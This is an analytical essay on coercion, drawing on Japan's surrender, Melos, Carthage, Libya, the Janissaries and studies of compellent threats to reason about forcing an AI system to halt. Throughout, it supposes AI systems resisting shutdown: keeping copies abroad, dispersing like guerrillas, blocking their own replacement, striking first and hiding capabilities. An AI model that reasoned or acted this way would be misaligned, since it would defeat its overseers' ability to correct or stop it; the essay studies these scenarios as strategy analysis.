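The dispute matters for machines because denial might work on a system that punishment would not. Japan's surrender is a poor guide to such a system if horror at Hiroshima caused it, but a better one if the leaders yielded because their plans had failed. Chijiwa thinks the critical event was the Soviet refusal to mediate, and that Japan might have answered the Potsdam Declaration differently had it known the Soviets would refuse. People trying to coerce an AI system might likewise achieve more by removing its last alternative, such as a foreign government willing to host it, than by threatening more damage.

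### Assurances about the emperor

Japan's leaders cared most about preserving the imperial system, which the Allies could easily have left in place. According to Hasegawa, the leaders were prepared to sacrifice millions more Japanese lives to preserve it. American firebombs killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima. During that time, the emperor worried about the safety of the three sacred treasures that symbolised his dynasty.

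An early draft of the Potsdam Declaration said that Japan could keep its emperor. President Truman and Secretary of State Byrnes removed the clause because they feared that a concession would encourage the Japanese military to hold out for more. A former secretary of state also warned Byrnes of a terrible political backlash at home if the United States made the offer and Japan rejected it. The assurance might have made it easier for Japan to surrender, but it could also have made the American threat look weaker.

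The clause would probably not have ended the war by itself. Even after both bombs and the Soviet attack, the military members of the council wanted Japan, besides keeping the throne, to avoid occupation and to control its own disarmament and war crimes trials. The emperor sided with those who asked only to keep the throne. Byrnes replied that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied commander, without promising to keep him or threatening to remove him.

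Japan accepted this ambiguity partly because its leaders expected a communist state to treat the imperial house more harshly than the United States would. On the night of 14 August, a group of officers seized the palace grounds to stop the surrender, but they failed within hours. The Americans let Hirohito stay on the throne without political power, and he reigned until 1989. They had a practical reason to keep him, since his orders had persuaded millions of soldiers to lay down their arms.

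Some Japanese leaders also welcomed an excuse to surrender. Navy Minister Yonai called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack "in a way a godsend", because the government could now end the war without admitting how much it feared unrest at home. Kido said that blaming defeat on science helped the military save face. People who had to approve a deal with an AI system would probably also need a way to save face, though the system itself might not.

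### What the four governments kept

| | What made the threat believable | What the weaker side was promised | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | Troops due within hours, no allies | Autonomy | A powerless president and German rule |
| Denmark | Troops in the capital, bombers overhead | Independence and self-government | An elected government until August 1943 |
| Finland | Two wars against the same enemy | A fixed border, base and reparations | An elected government and its own army |
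| Japan | Ruined cities, blockade, Soviet invasion | Rule under an Allied commander | Occupation until 1952, with the emperor still on the throne |

In every one of these cases, the stronger side had already begun to act before the weaker government yielded, even if it had only sent bombers into the air. This suggests that a warning alone may not stop an AI system, although governments that give in to warnings early leave less dramatic records and may be missing from these cases.

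The victors kept their promises longest where breaking them would have harmed their own interests. Finland could have fought again. Denmark supplied food and ran its own administration, and the Americans needed the emperor's authority to govern Japan with limited resources. The Czechs had given up their fortifications in 1938 and their army in 1939, so they could do little to resist except work slowly in the factories. But the victors also had different aims. Nazi racial ideology placed Danes well above Czechs, and the United States did not want to annex Japan. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the weaker side's leverage from that of the victor's intentions.

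Fighting before yielding seems to have helped Finland, but only if the alternative was annexation. It may have helped Japan slightly, since American officials first considered softer terms because they feared the losses an invasion would bring. They put possible American battle deaths as high as 40,000. But Japan suffered months of bombing while it waited. Denmark's brief fight changed little. Its later resistance led to the loss of its self-rule but improved its standing with the Allies, who admitted it as a founding member of the United Nations in 1945. The Czechs hardly resisted either time, and the second terms they received were far worse than the first.

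Refusing can also end in destruction, as it did for the island of Melos, and so can complying, as Carthage found.

### Where a machine's position differs

Hácha told Hitler that in 50 years people would probably regard his decision as fortunate. He could think this because the Czechs would outlive their state. The Danish government also had a population to save. An AI system facing permanent deletion would have nothing comparable, unless it cared about a goal that somebody else would go on pursuing. Japan's leaders were closer to such a system, because they were willing to lose much of their population to preserve the throne. They could still surrender, since the Allies could take their army and empire but leave them the throne. A system that mainly wanted to keep running could not make that trade with people who demanded that it stop permanently.

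All four governments also knew their enemies well. The Finns had lived beside Russia for centuries, and the Japanese could compare how two possible victors would probably treat their emperor. An AI system might have a great deal of information about people in general, but no record of how they treat machines that surrender. Their treatment of the first system to yield would create that record, so people who expect to face more such systems would have a reason to keep their word.

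Finland's settlement is the most attractive model for an AI system and probably the hardest to copy. The Finns could rely on it partly because their army could fight again. People would want a halted AI system to be unable to resist again, which would leave it dependent on their goodwill, as Hácha was on Hitler's.

Czechoslovakia and Denmark recovered their independence in 1945 because other countries defeated Germany. A state that yields can survive as a population, a legal claim or a group of exiles until somebody rescues it. A stored copy of an AI system could also survive, but it would run again only if someone had access to the files and a reason to run it.

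## Historical cases in which refusal or surrender ended in destruction

Threats of destruction are complicated to use because weaker parties sometimes resist overwhelming force, and complying does not always keep them safe. In 416 BC the island of Melos refused to submit to Athens, though it had almost no chance of winning. In 149 BC Carthage handed its weapons to Rome, which then ordered the Carthaginians to leave so that it could demolish their city. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later foreign aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. The Janissaries, an infantry corps of the Ottoman Empire, used revolts to block reform for two centuries, until a sultan turned his artillery on them in 1826.

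### Melos, 416 BC

Athens had the strongest navy in Greece and collected tribute from nearly all the Aegean islands. Melos, originally a colony of Athens's rival Sparta, wanted to stay out of the war between the two cities. In the summer of 416 BC, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos (about 3,000 in the translation in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*). Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue in *The Peloponnesian War*. He was in exile from Athens and did not hear them, so the speeches are his reconstruction.

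The Athenians offered to let the Melians keep their land if they became tribute-paying allies. The Athenians refused to discuss justice, saying that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must", and would talk only about how Melos could survive.

The Melians asked to remain neutral. The Athenians answered that Melian friendship would harm them more than Melian hostility. They said their subjects believed that a state kept its independence only by being strong, and that if Athens left one alone it must be afraid. They added that letting a weak island defy a naval power would look especially bad. The Melians warned that an attack on them would turn every other neutral state against Athens. The Athenians replied that they worried less about free cities on the mainland, which they expected to be slow to take precautions, than about independent islanders and resentful subjects.

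Athens had little room to bargain because a concession to Melos might have encouraged hundreds of other cities to ask for the same. People confronting one AI system while other systems watched could have a similar reason to reject a compromise that would suit both sides.

The Melians also expected Sparta to rescue them out of shame and kinship. When the Athenians scoffed, the Melians argued that helping was in Sparta's interest too, because it would lose its friends' trust if it abandoned its own colony. They said Sparta's ships could slip past the Athenians at sea, or its army could attack Athenian territory instead. The Athenians replied that only people who could survive a loss should rely on hope. They said the Spartans rarely took risks and were unlikely to cross to an island while Athens controlled the sea, and added that Athens had never abandoned a siege for fear of another enemy.

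The Melians refused to give up a freedom they had enjoyed for 700 years. The Athenians built a wall around the city and left troops to starve it out. The Melians twice captured part of the siege lines, and once brought in grain, but Sparta sent no help. After Athens sent reinforcements and someone inside betrayed the city, the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery, and settled 500 colonists on the island. Sparta did not expel the colonists and bring the surviving Melians home until 405 BC.

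Whether the Melians were foolish to refuse depends on how bad submission would have been for them. Suppose they valued independence at 1 and destruction at 0. If they valued paying tribute at 0.7, they should have refused only if they had more than a 70% chance of staying independent. If they valued it at 0.1, a chance of just over 10% would have been enough. They called submission slavery, which suggests they valued it little. A machine that expects people to delete it after it complies is in a similar position.

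The Melians also had some reason to doubt that Athens would carry out its threat. In 426 BC an Athenian force of 2,000 men had ravaged their countryside and left. A year or two later Athens demanded tribute, Melos refused, and Athens did nothing because it was busy fighting Sparta. Operators who warn an AI system several times without acting could likewise teach it that their threats are safe to ignore.

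The Athenians were right that Sparta would not rescue Melos, but the Melians had no reason to trust an enemy's opinion of their ally. An AI system that was counting on copies abroad might be just as sceptical if the people threatening it said they had found and deleted every copy, so they would need to give it proof it could check.

Destroying Melos probably did little for Athens's reputation. After Athens lost a large expedition to Sicily in 413 BC, revolts broke out across its empire. Fear of Athens seems to have depended more on its current strength than on what it had done to Melos.

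### Carthage, 149 to 146 BC

Carthage, in what is now Tunisia, had lost two long wars with Rome. The peace treaty of 201 BC forbade it to fight without Rome's permission, and Rome's ally Masinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia, used this to take Carthaginian land. Carthage finally fought back in 151 BC, but it lost its army and gave Rome a pretext for war. Appian writes that the same messenger brought the news that Rome had declared war and that its fleet had sailed (*The Punic Wars* 16). The Carthaginians offered to settle on any terms they could get.

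Rome then made three demands, one at a time:

| Roman demand | Roman promise | Carthage's response |
|---|---|---|
| 300 children of the noblest families as hostages within 30 days | Freedom, self-government and its land in Africa | Sent them early |
| All weapons, public and private | Protection from Hasdrubal, a hostile Carthaginian general | Gave up armour for 200,000 men and 2,000 catapults |
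| Abandon the city and move at least 15 km inland | Its own laws in the new place | Went to war |

The Senate publicly approved the first promise but privately told the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, to follow their secret instructions. The promise also required Carthage to obey whatever the consuls ordered next. The Carthaginians were suspicious, partly because Rome did not guarantee the children's return. Polybius, a Greek historian who later accompanied the Roman army, adds that they were alarmed that Rome's answer did not mention the city itself.

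When the consul Censorinus announced the third demand, a Carthaginian envoy named Banno asked how Rome could destroy Carthage and still keep its promise to leave it free. He even suggested that the Romans kill the inhabitants and spare the city, according to Appian's *The Punic Wars 17*. Censorinus replied, according to *The Punic Wars 18*, "We consider you to be Carthage, not the ground and buildings where you live." He also argued that the sight of their empty harbour would always tempt the Carthaginians to rebuild their fleet.

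Operators could play the same trick on an AI system. They might promise to preserve "the system" if it halted, then say afterwards that they had meant a stored file which nobody would ever run. They would have kept their word in about the same sense as Censorinus did. A useful promise would have to specify what they would keep, who could run it and when.

The envoys expected their own people to kill them, so they asked Censorinus to bring his fleet to the city and frighten the inhabitants into obeying. He anchored twenty warships beside it, but the threat failed. According to Appian's *The Punic Wars 19*, crowds tore apart senators who had advised giving up the hostages and weapons, and the senate declared war the same day. The senate also freed the slaves and made peace with Hasdrubal, who now had 30,000 men and whom it had earlier condemned to death to please Rome.

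The Carthaginians turned their temples into workshops. Each day they made 100 shields, 300 swords, 500 darts and javelins, and 1,000 missiles for catapults, and women cut off their hair to make catapult strings. At that rate, 200,000 shields would have taken about five and a half years. But the consuls gave them time to rearm, because they thought they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked. Carthage also still had its walls, about 15 metres high and three deep on the landward side. The siege lasted three years. In 146 BC the Romans broke in, spent six days killing and burning their way through the streets, and sold some 50,000 survivors into slavery. The Senate then forbade anyone to live on the site, according to Appian's *The Punic Wars 27*.

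Historians trust this sequence of events more than Appian's numbers. He wrote about three centuries later and probably relied largely on Polybius, a friend of the Roman commander who took the city. Appian gives the Roman army 84,000 men, while modern estimates range from 40,000 to 50,000. His figure for the surrendered armour also looks high. The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Raising Carthaginian Armies, Part I*, estimates that Carthage had about 162,000 men under arms at its peak in 215 BC, but many of them came from Spain, Gaul and Italy, where Carthage could no longer recruit by 149 BC. Appian's figure is still possible, because an arsenal can hold more armour than there are soldiers to wear it. Polybius also gives 300 as the number of hostages, but this is weak confirmation if Appian copied it from him.

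Rome destroyed Carthage after its people, who had already given up their weapons, refused an order to move inland. People often cite the case as proof that disarming is fatal, but many more Carthaginians would probably have lived if they had obeyed. Obeying would still have ruined them, since a large part of the population made its living from the sea. Rome had demanded so much that complying looked hardly better than fighting.

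Carthage gave Rome the hostages and weapons because each concession seemed better than war. If Rome had announced all three demands at the start, Carthage might well have fought while it was still armed. An AI system that knew this history could reasonably interpret an order to halt as the first of several demands. Operators could reassure it somewhat by listing all their demands in advance and by leaving it some bargaining power until they had done what they promised. These measures would not help if the operators had secret instructions like the consuls', and operators might not know in advance everything they would need to demand.

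### Libya, 2003 to 2011

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, agreed with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had no nuclear weapons, but it had a largely complete warhead design and 4,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium, according to a news report reposted on StrategyPage. In exchange, he was to get diplomatic recognition and economic aid.

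Libya's relations with the West improved, but in February 2011 Libyans rose up against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. The United Nations Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians, and American, French and British aircraft began bombing his army on 19 March. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

Three days after the bombing began, a North Korean foreign ministry official called the 2003 deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (National Review, *This is frightening*, 2011). The official accused the United States of winning Libya over with "sweet words" about security and better relations (Workers World, *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*), and said that a country could keep the peace only through its own strength (Council on Foreign Relations, *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea*). The statement was awkward for the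 United States, which had recommended the Libyan deal to North Korea as a model (PRI, 2011).

North Korea returned to the theme in 2013, after another nuclear test, when its news agency pointed to the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programmes halfway, according to TRANSCEND's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*. When the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed following the Libyan model in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel a planned summit.

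Iran drew a similar lesson. In March 2011 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Gaddafi had packed up his nuclear equipment and shipped it to the West, and he contrasted Libya's situation with Iran's.

*U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings* (Hwang, 2011) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its disarmament. He may have been right about why the bombing happened, since Gaddafi's attacks on the rebels were reason enough. But disarmament can make an attack less risky without being the reason for it. In 2017 Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, said publicly that the unfortunate lesson of Libya was never to give up nuclear weapons. His statement is better evidence than North Korea's because it did not help his government.

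North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Libya's fate cannot explain why it built them. At most, Libya's fate gave the government another reason to keep them. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favoured disarmament would now keep quiet. That is plausible, but outsiders could not observe any such debate.

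Nobody knows whether keeping the nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. Libya might not have finished a bomb by 2011. A bomb would have been of little use against rebels in his own cities, though it might have kept foreign aircraft away.

It is also debatable whether the West broke its word. It had promised Gaddafi better relations but had not promised to tolerate whatever he did to his own people. Barack Obama and David Cameron, who ordered the American and British bombing, had not been in office in 2003. France, which struck first, had not negotiated the deal. From Gaddafi's point of view this hardly mattered, because he could not get his weapons programme back when Western governments changed.

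Promises to a halted AI system might have to last much longer than eight years. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new government will abandon a promise, the chance of this happening within eight years is 34%. Even at 1% a year, the chance over 50 years is 39%. A law that is hard to repeal would lower the risk, and so would letting the system keep something that later governments needed. This is the commitment problem of the bargaining model, made harder because the people who make the promise may not be the ones who have to keep it.

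### The Janissaries, 1622 to 1826

The Janissaries were a military corps of the Ottoman state, which eventually destroyed them. The sultans created the corps in the fourteenth century and for a long time filled it with boys whom they took from Christian families, converted to Islam and trained as soldiers. The boys were legally the sultan's slaves, and the sultans expected them to be loyal because, without families or land, they would depend on their master for everything.

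This worked less well as the rules loosened. Janissaries married, enrolled their sons and went into trade. By the early nineteenth century the payroll listed more than 100,000 men, many of whom never fought. Reform threatened their income and privileges, and they had the weapons to resist it.

In 1622 the Janissaries deposed and killed Osman II, whom they suspected of planning to replace them. They helped to depose other sultans in 1648, 1703 and 1730. Selim III built a separate army with European training, and in 1807 rebels backed by the Janissaries forced him to disband it. They deposed him anyway. Mahmud II became sultan the following year, and his chief minister tried to create another new force but died in the Janissary revolt that followed. Mahmud survived partly because he had ordered the killing of his half-brother, which left no other man in the dynasty to replace him.

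The Janissaries were very good at deterrence, because everyone knew what they opposed and they had shown that they could remove a sultan. They were less good at assurance, since they deposed Selim III even after he gave them what they wanted.

Mahmud waited 18 years before he tried again. In that time he promoted loyal officers, strengthened the artillery and won over the religious leaders. In May 1826 he announced a new drilled force, but recruited it from the Janissary battalions and got their senior officers to agree in writing. When the Janissaries mutinied in June, his gunners bombarded and burned their barracks in Istanbul. Mahmud abolished the corps, and thousands of Janissaries died in the barracks or in the executions that followed, though estimates vary widely.

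He used brute force because a threat would only have warned them. Owners who wanted to replace an armed AI system could have the same reason for secrecy if the system could block its own replacement. The system might work this out and treat any new force as preparation for an attack, which could lead it to act first.

Mahmud's victory also left the empire weak. Russia defeated it in the war of 1828–29, before the new army had much experience, and Egypt's rebellious governor defeated it in 1832. A state that had handed its defence to AI-controlled machines might be similarly weak while it replaced them. If it feared its neighbours more than its machines, it might keep putting off replacing them.

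Of the four cases, the Janissaries are the closest to machines armed by their owners. The state gave them their weapons and needed them for its defence, whereas Melos, Carthage and Libya all had governments of their own. The Janissaries mostly used their power to stop anyone from replacing them, and did not try to conquer the empire or govern it themselves. An AI system that commanded a country's drones could do a lot of damage with equally limited aims.

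AI systems differ from the Janissaries in several ways that favour the AI systems. Mahmud had gunners who were independent of the Janissaries and willing to shoot at them. If the same AI model ran a country's infantry robots and its artillery, the government would have no such force to call on. The Janissaries also lived in barracks that everybody could find, whereas destroying one copy of an AI system could leave others elsewhere. Waiting helped the sultan because the Janissaries had become worse soldiers over the generations, but it could help AI systems, which have been getting more capable.

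Other differences favour the owners of AI systems. No sultan could examine a Janissary's mind, restrict him to one task or retrain him overnight. People can test an AI system before arming it and keep its ammunition and power supply under separate control. The Janissaries' neighbours and customers sometimes joined their revolts. An AI system might have sympathisers, but it would not automatically have that kind of local support.

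It is unclear whether the empire would have been better off with obedient Janissaries. The best-known account of their destruction comes from the sultan's chronicler, who portrays them as corrupt rebels. But some modern historians see them partly as a check on the sultan's power, since ordinary people had few other ways to resist him. An armed system that always obeyed its owner would remove that kind of check, which is a reason for anyone worried about how governments might use such systems to want to keep some human soldiers who can refuse an order.

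### Why famous cases mislead

These four cases are a poor basis for estimating the risks of yielding or refusing, because people remember them for how badly they ended. Suppose that 900 weak parties yield to a threat and 100 refuse, and the stronger side destroys 18 of those that yield (2%) and 30 of those that refuse (30%). Someone who read only about these 48 disasters would find that more than a third of the victims had yielded, and might conclude that yielding was nearly as dangerous as refusing, when refusing was 15 times as dangerous.

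Each famous case has a quieter counterpart that ended differently:

| Famous case | Counterpart | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Melos refused to pay tribute | Most other Aegean islands paid Athens | They generally kept their cities and land |
| Carthage disarmed and then fought | The nearby city of Utica joined Rome before the war | Rome gave it Carthage's own territory |
| Libya gave up its weapons programmes | South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990 | Nobody attacked it |
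| The sultan destroyed the Janissaries | Egypt's Mamluks, also slave soldiers, seized power in 1250 | They ruled for more than 250 years |

These counterparts are hand-picked too, and other choices would give a different impression. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, among others, and Russia later invaded it. Denmark and Japan kept much more after yielding than Carthage did, but they are also famous cases. To learn how often threats work, researchers would also have to count little-known cases, including those in which the weaker side gave in.

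The surviving histories are also one-sided. Thucydides was an Athenian, and Devereaux points out that no Carthaginian sources survive. Our only account of how Rome justified its last demand is a speech that Greek writers either recorded or invented.

The bias could affect a confrontation with an AI system. Language models learn from human writing, which covers Melos and Carthage far more than cities that paid tribute and were left in peace. A model that relied on those stories might overestimate the danger of giving up its weapons, as North Korea may have done after seeing what happened in Libya.

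## Statistical studies of threats between states

Famous cases overrepresent disasters, so we can learn how often threats work only by counting the forgotten ones too. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 occasions on which one state threatened another with force to make it change something. The target complied fully in 87 of them (41.4%).

### Counting threats and successes

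A threat enters Sechser's dataset if one state demands a material change from another, such as the return of land, and makes clear that it will use force if the other refuses. The demand must be explicit, but troop movements can convey the threat of force.

Sechser's dataset excludes threats between states already at war, such as the Potsdam Declaration. It also excludes threats meant to prevent something that has not happened yet, such as China's warning to the United States in 1950 not to enter North Korea. American troops had not yet crossed the border, although the American government had already approved the move. The dataset does include bluffs, as well as demands that may have been only a pretext for war, because the target could not be sure at the time that they were insincere.

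A threat counts as a success only if the target fully complies. A separate variable records whether the challenger (the state that made the threat) later got what it wanted by fighting. For example, Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition drove it out, so the dataset records a failed threat followed by successful brute force.

| Challenger | Threats | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
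| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilised troops or otherwise displayed force | 162 | 50% |
| Did not | 48 | 13% |

Sechser warns that these simple comparisons cannot replace an analysis that accounts for several influences at once. For instance, displays of force may have made threats more believable, but challengers may also have mobilised troops mainly when they were serious about their threats.

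Deterrence seems to work somewhat more often than compellence. Sechser cites two earlier studies in which threats to protect another state succeeded 59% and 50% of the time. Schelling would have expected this difference, but the studies cover different kinds of crisis.

### Why strong challengers might fail more often

Oddly, threats by states with larger military budgets succeeded less often. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that this is because targets fear that giving in will invite more demands. He extends the bargaining model to include reputation, measured by what the target expects to lose later if giving in makes it look weak.

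Suppose a disputed territory is worth 1, and the target of a threat would lose 0.8 by fighting and 0.2 in reputation by giving in. The target will then hand over territory worth up to 0.6. A challenger that knows this can ask for 0.6, or ask for more and offer something in return. A threat can therefore succeed even when the target fears that giving in will invite further demands.

The trouble comes when the challenger does not know the reputation cost. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the target will always accept a demand for 0.5, but it will refuse a demand for 0.7 half the time. The larger demand is the better choice for any challenger to whom war is worth more than 0.3. A strong state that values war at 0.45 can expect 0.575 from the gamble, so it takes it, and half of its threats fail. (The numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Sechser.)

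Sechser argues that military strength makes a challenger more likely to misjudge its target. Giving in to a powerful challenger does more damage to the target's reputation, because the challenger can return with further demands. Powerful challengers tend to underestimate this damage and offer too little compensation. Sechser uses the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 as an example.

The test in the dataset is much less strict than the theory. The success rates of 36% and 60% fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. Weak states may threaten stronger ones only when they are confident of success, since a war could ruin them. Strong states may also demand more than weak ones do.

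A game theorist writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva shows how much the size of the demand matters. Imagine that a war would give a strong challenger 80% of a territory and a weak one 20%. Neither challenger knows whether the defender would find the war as painful as losing another 1% of the territory or another 10%. The strong state could safely demand 81%, and the weak one 21%. If both gamble, the strong state demands 90% and the weak one 30%. Each succeeds half the time, but the strong state gets far more. Sechser's dataset does not measure the size of demands on such a scale, so it cannot show that strength is useless in bargaining, though it does show that strong states cannot count on getting what they demand.

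### Whether nuclear weapons help

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of military strength. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) reanalysed the dataset in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion. They used a stricter rule, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. About 30% of threats succeeded under this rule. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% in all other cases.

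The statistical model accounts for conventional strength, past conflict, the stakes and displays of force. It predicts a success rate of 29% for a nuclear-armed challenger and 41% for one without nuclear weapons, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is evidence that nuclear weapons don't help a challenger, but it doesn't show that they reduce the chance of success. Looser definitions of success and different measures of arsenal size gave the same result.

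Nuclear-armed states had only ten successes, and that number is inflated. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, points out that three of the ten are the same event. The United States, Britain and France jointly demanded in 1994 that Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo, and the book counts this as three successes, one for each country. Perkovich also reports the book's results for 348 territorial disputes, including those in which no one made an explicit threat. Nuclear-armed states won concessions at a rate of 35%, and other states at 36%.

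Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons rarely help a state force another to give something up. The weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, since they could destroy the city or kill the hostages that the state wants. Using them would bring a severe international backlash. And a state trying to change the status quo rarely has its own survival at stake, so its opponent doubts that it would accept that backlash. In 1968, for example, North Korea had no nuclear weapons but kept the American ship *Pueblo* despite the United States' nuclear arsenal. People in a conflict with an AI system might have more at stake than any of these states, which would make their extreme threats easier to believe.

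### Kroenig's contrary result

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

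Kroenig (2013) argues that states with larger nuclear arsenals tend to win crises because they are willing to run a greater risk of war. Suppose a state would lose 10 units of value by backing down and 100 in a nuclear war. It should then accept up to a 10% risk of war to make the other side yield. If a larger arsenal could destroy enough enemy weapons to halve the state's losses in a war, it should accept up to 20%. By the same reasoning, an AI system with well-protected backups could have an advantage over people even if it had no warheads, because it might lose less in a nuclear war and so could accept a higher risk of one.

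The two results come from very different samples:

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 threats, most by states without nuclear weapons | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states |
| Comparison | States with and without nuclear weapons, and different arsenal sizes | Larger and smaller arsenals |
| Success | The target meets all demands without a fight | The state achieves its basic goals in the crisis |

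A state can win a crisis without making a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann note that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither state had threatened the other. Kroenig's 52 pairings also come from only 20 crises, so they amount to far fewer than 52 independent tests.

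Kroenig replies that if Sechser's dataset makes military weakness look like an advantage, its coding must be biased, because that result contradicts 2,000 years of thinking about how the strong treat the weak. A reader pointed out that the Melians refused to yield, so Athens had to destroy them. Kroenig accepted that the threat had failed but maintained that nothing in history suggests the weak are generally better at coercion. Both points are fair. Strength clearly helps states take things by force, but most of this dispute is about whether it helps them get things without a fight.

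Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample is better for judging whether threats work, because every case in it contains a threat. But few of those threats directly involved nuclear weapons. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser found only ten occasions since 1945 on which a state demanded a change and explicitly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon. They judge that three plausibly succeeded: against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. Ten cases are too few to show how often such threats succeed. Even if they were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Historians also still dispute what made Japan surrender.

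### Threats that leave no record

All these figures leave out threats so strong that nobody tests them. Suppose 1,000 governments each consider seizing a neighbour's land, and 900 drop the idea because the neighbour has a powerful ally. The other 100 prepare to attack, the ally warns them, and 50 back down. A researcher who counted only the warnings would find that deterrence worked half the time, even though the ally's strength had prevented 950 of the 1,000 attacks. Success rates of 50% or 59% may greatly understate how well deterrence works.

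An error in the other direction is also possible, because some of those 900 governments might not have attacked anyway. Critics of earlier deterrence studies complained that some recorded successes involved states that may not have planned to attack. Sechser thinks compellence is easier to judge, since the target has to do something visible that it probably wouldn't have done otherwise.

Selection of this kind also affects which states end up in a crisis. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, find that having the larger arsenal is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size, but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. They argue that a vastly weaker state will normally give in before a crisis begins, because it could be annihilated. It will stand firm only if backing down also threatens its existence, in which case it will run enormous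 risks. An AI system that expected to be deleted if it complied would be in the same position, so the systems that ended up in open confrontation with people could be the ones least likely to yield.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps have paid too little attention to selection. When a crisis builds up gradually, the sides that remain are well matched in strength and commitment, so neither factor predicts who will win. They expect a large nuclear advantage to matter more when a threat comes as a surprise, because the target had no chance to drop out beforehand, and they cite Japan in 1945 as an example. If they are right, a weapon that one side had kept secret could be unusually effective for coercion, which would give both people and AI systems another reason to hide their capabilities.

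Researchers can test for some of these effects. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51% of nuclear-armed challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of other challengers' demands. This is the opposite of what we would expect if nuclear-armed states failed because they made harder demands. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* found no reduction in the crises that nuclear-armed opponents started against states with superior arsenals. We would expect a reduction if superior arsenals deterred opponents before a crisis began. These results make it less likely that the data miss a large benefit of nuclear superiority, but they provide little evidence about threats against opponents that never considered a challenge.

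The same problem makes it hard to learn anything from the absence of wars between AI systems and states. Deterrence could explain this absence, but so could AI systems having no wish to fight or, as seems more likely at present, no ability to.

### When the weaker side fights

A side that refuses to yield may also win. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger in population and armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30% of them, and its share grew over time to around half of the wars after 1950.

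Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome of a war between unequal sides depends on how their strategies interact. A direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, avoids them and wears down the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won about three quarters of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won more than 60% of those in which they used opposite approaches. Those wars dragged on until the stronger side's public or leaders gave up.

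A 30% chance of winning could make refusal reasonable, as it did in the shutdown model when complying carried a high enough risk of deletion. But the figure probably overstates weak parties' chances in general, since many with no hope of winning must have yielded without a war.

An AI system that scattered its copies and waited would be using something like an indirect approach. It would need electricity and somebody else's computers, instead of the villagers who often hide and feed guerrillas. People might also be harder to wear down than the United States, which could leave Vietnam and be safe at home, because they could not withdraw from an AI system spreading through their own networks.

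### From governments to machines

Every challenger and target in these studies was a human government. Sechser's dataset also excludes threats against rebels and terrorist groups, although an AI system in control of a port would be more like these groups than like a state. The 41.4% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often people could make such a system yield.

Sechser lists several reasons why compellence is harder than deterrence, and these may be more useful than the rate itself. Two of them, the challenger's burden of moving first and the target's fear of new demands, could apply to any opponent that plans ahead. Two others, the humiliation of giving in and the human tendency to fight harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, depend on psychology. A machine might have neither, although a language model could have learned something similar from human writing.

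Reputation could matter more to an AI system than to a state if every copy had to live with the precedent that one copy set. Operators could try to compensate by demanding less or offering more, as Sechser recommends to strong challengers. *Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* argues that US threats often fail because policymakers demand too much, although in theory the United States should make threats only when it expects the target to give in. Sometimes they demand so much that conceding would endanger the target's survival, as accepting permanent shutdown would for an AI system.

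None of this work shows how much it would help to offer assurances. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, note that researchers have only recently begun to give assurances the attention they deserve. Sechser's dataset records whether the challenger displayed force but not whether it promised anything in return for compliance.

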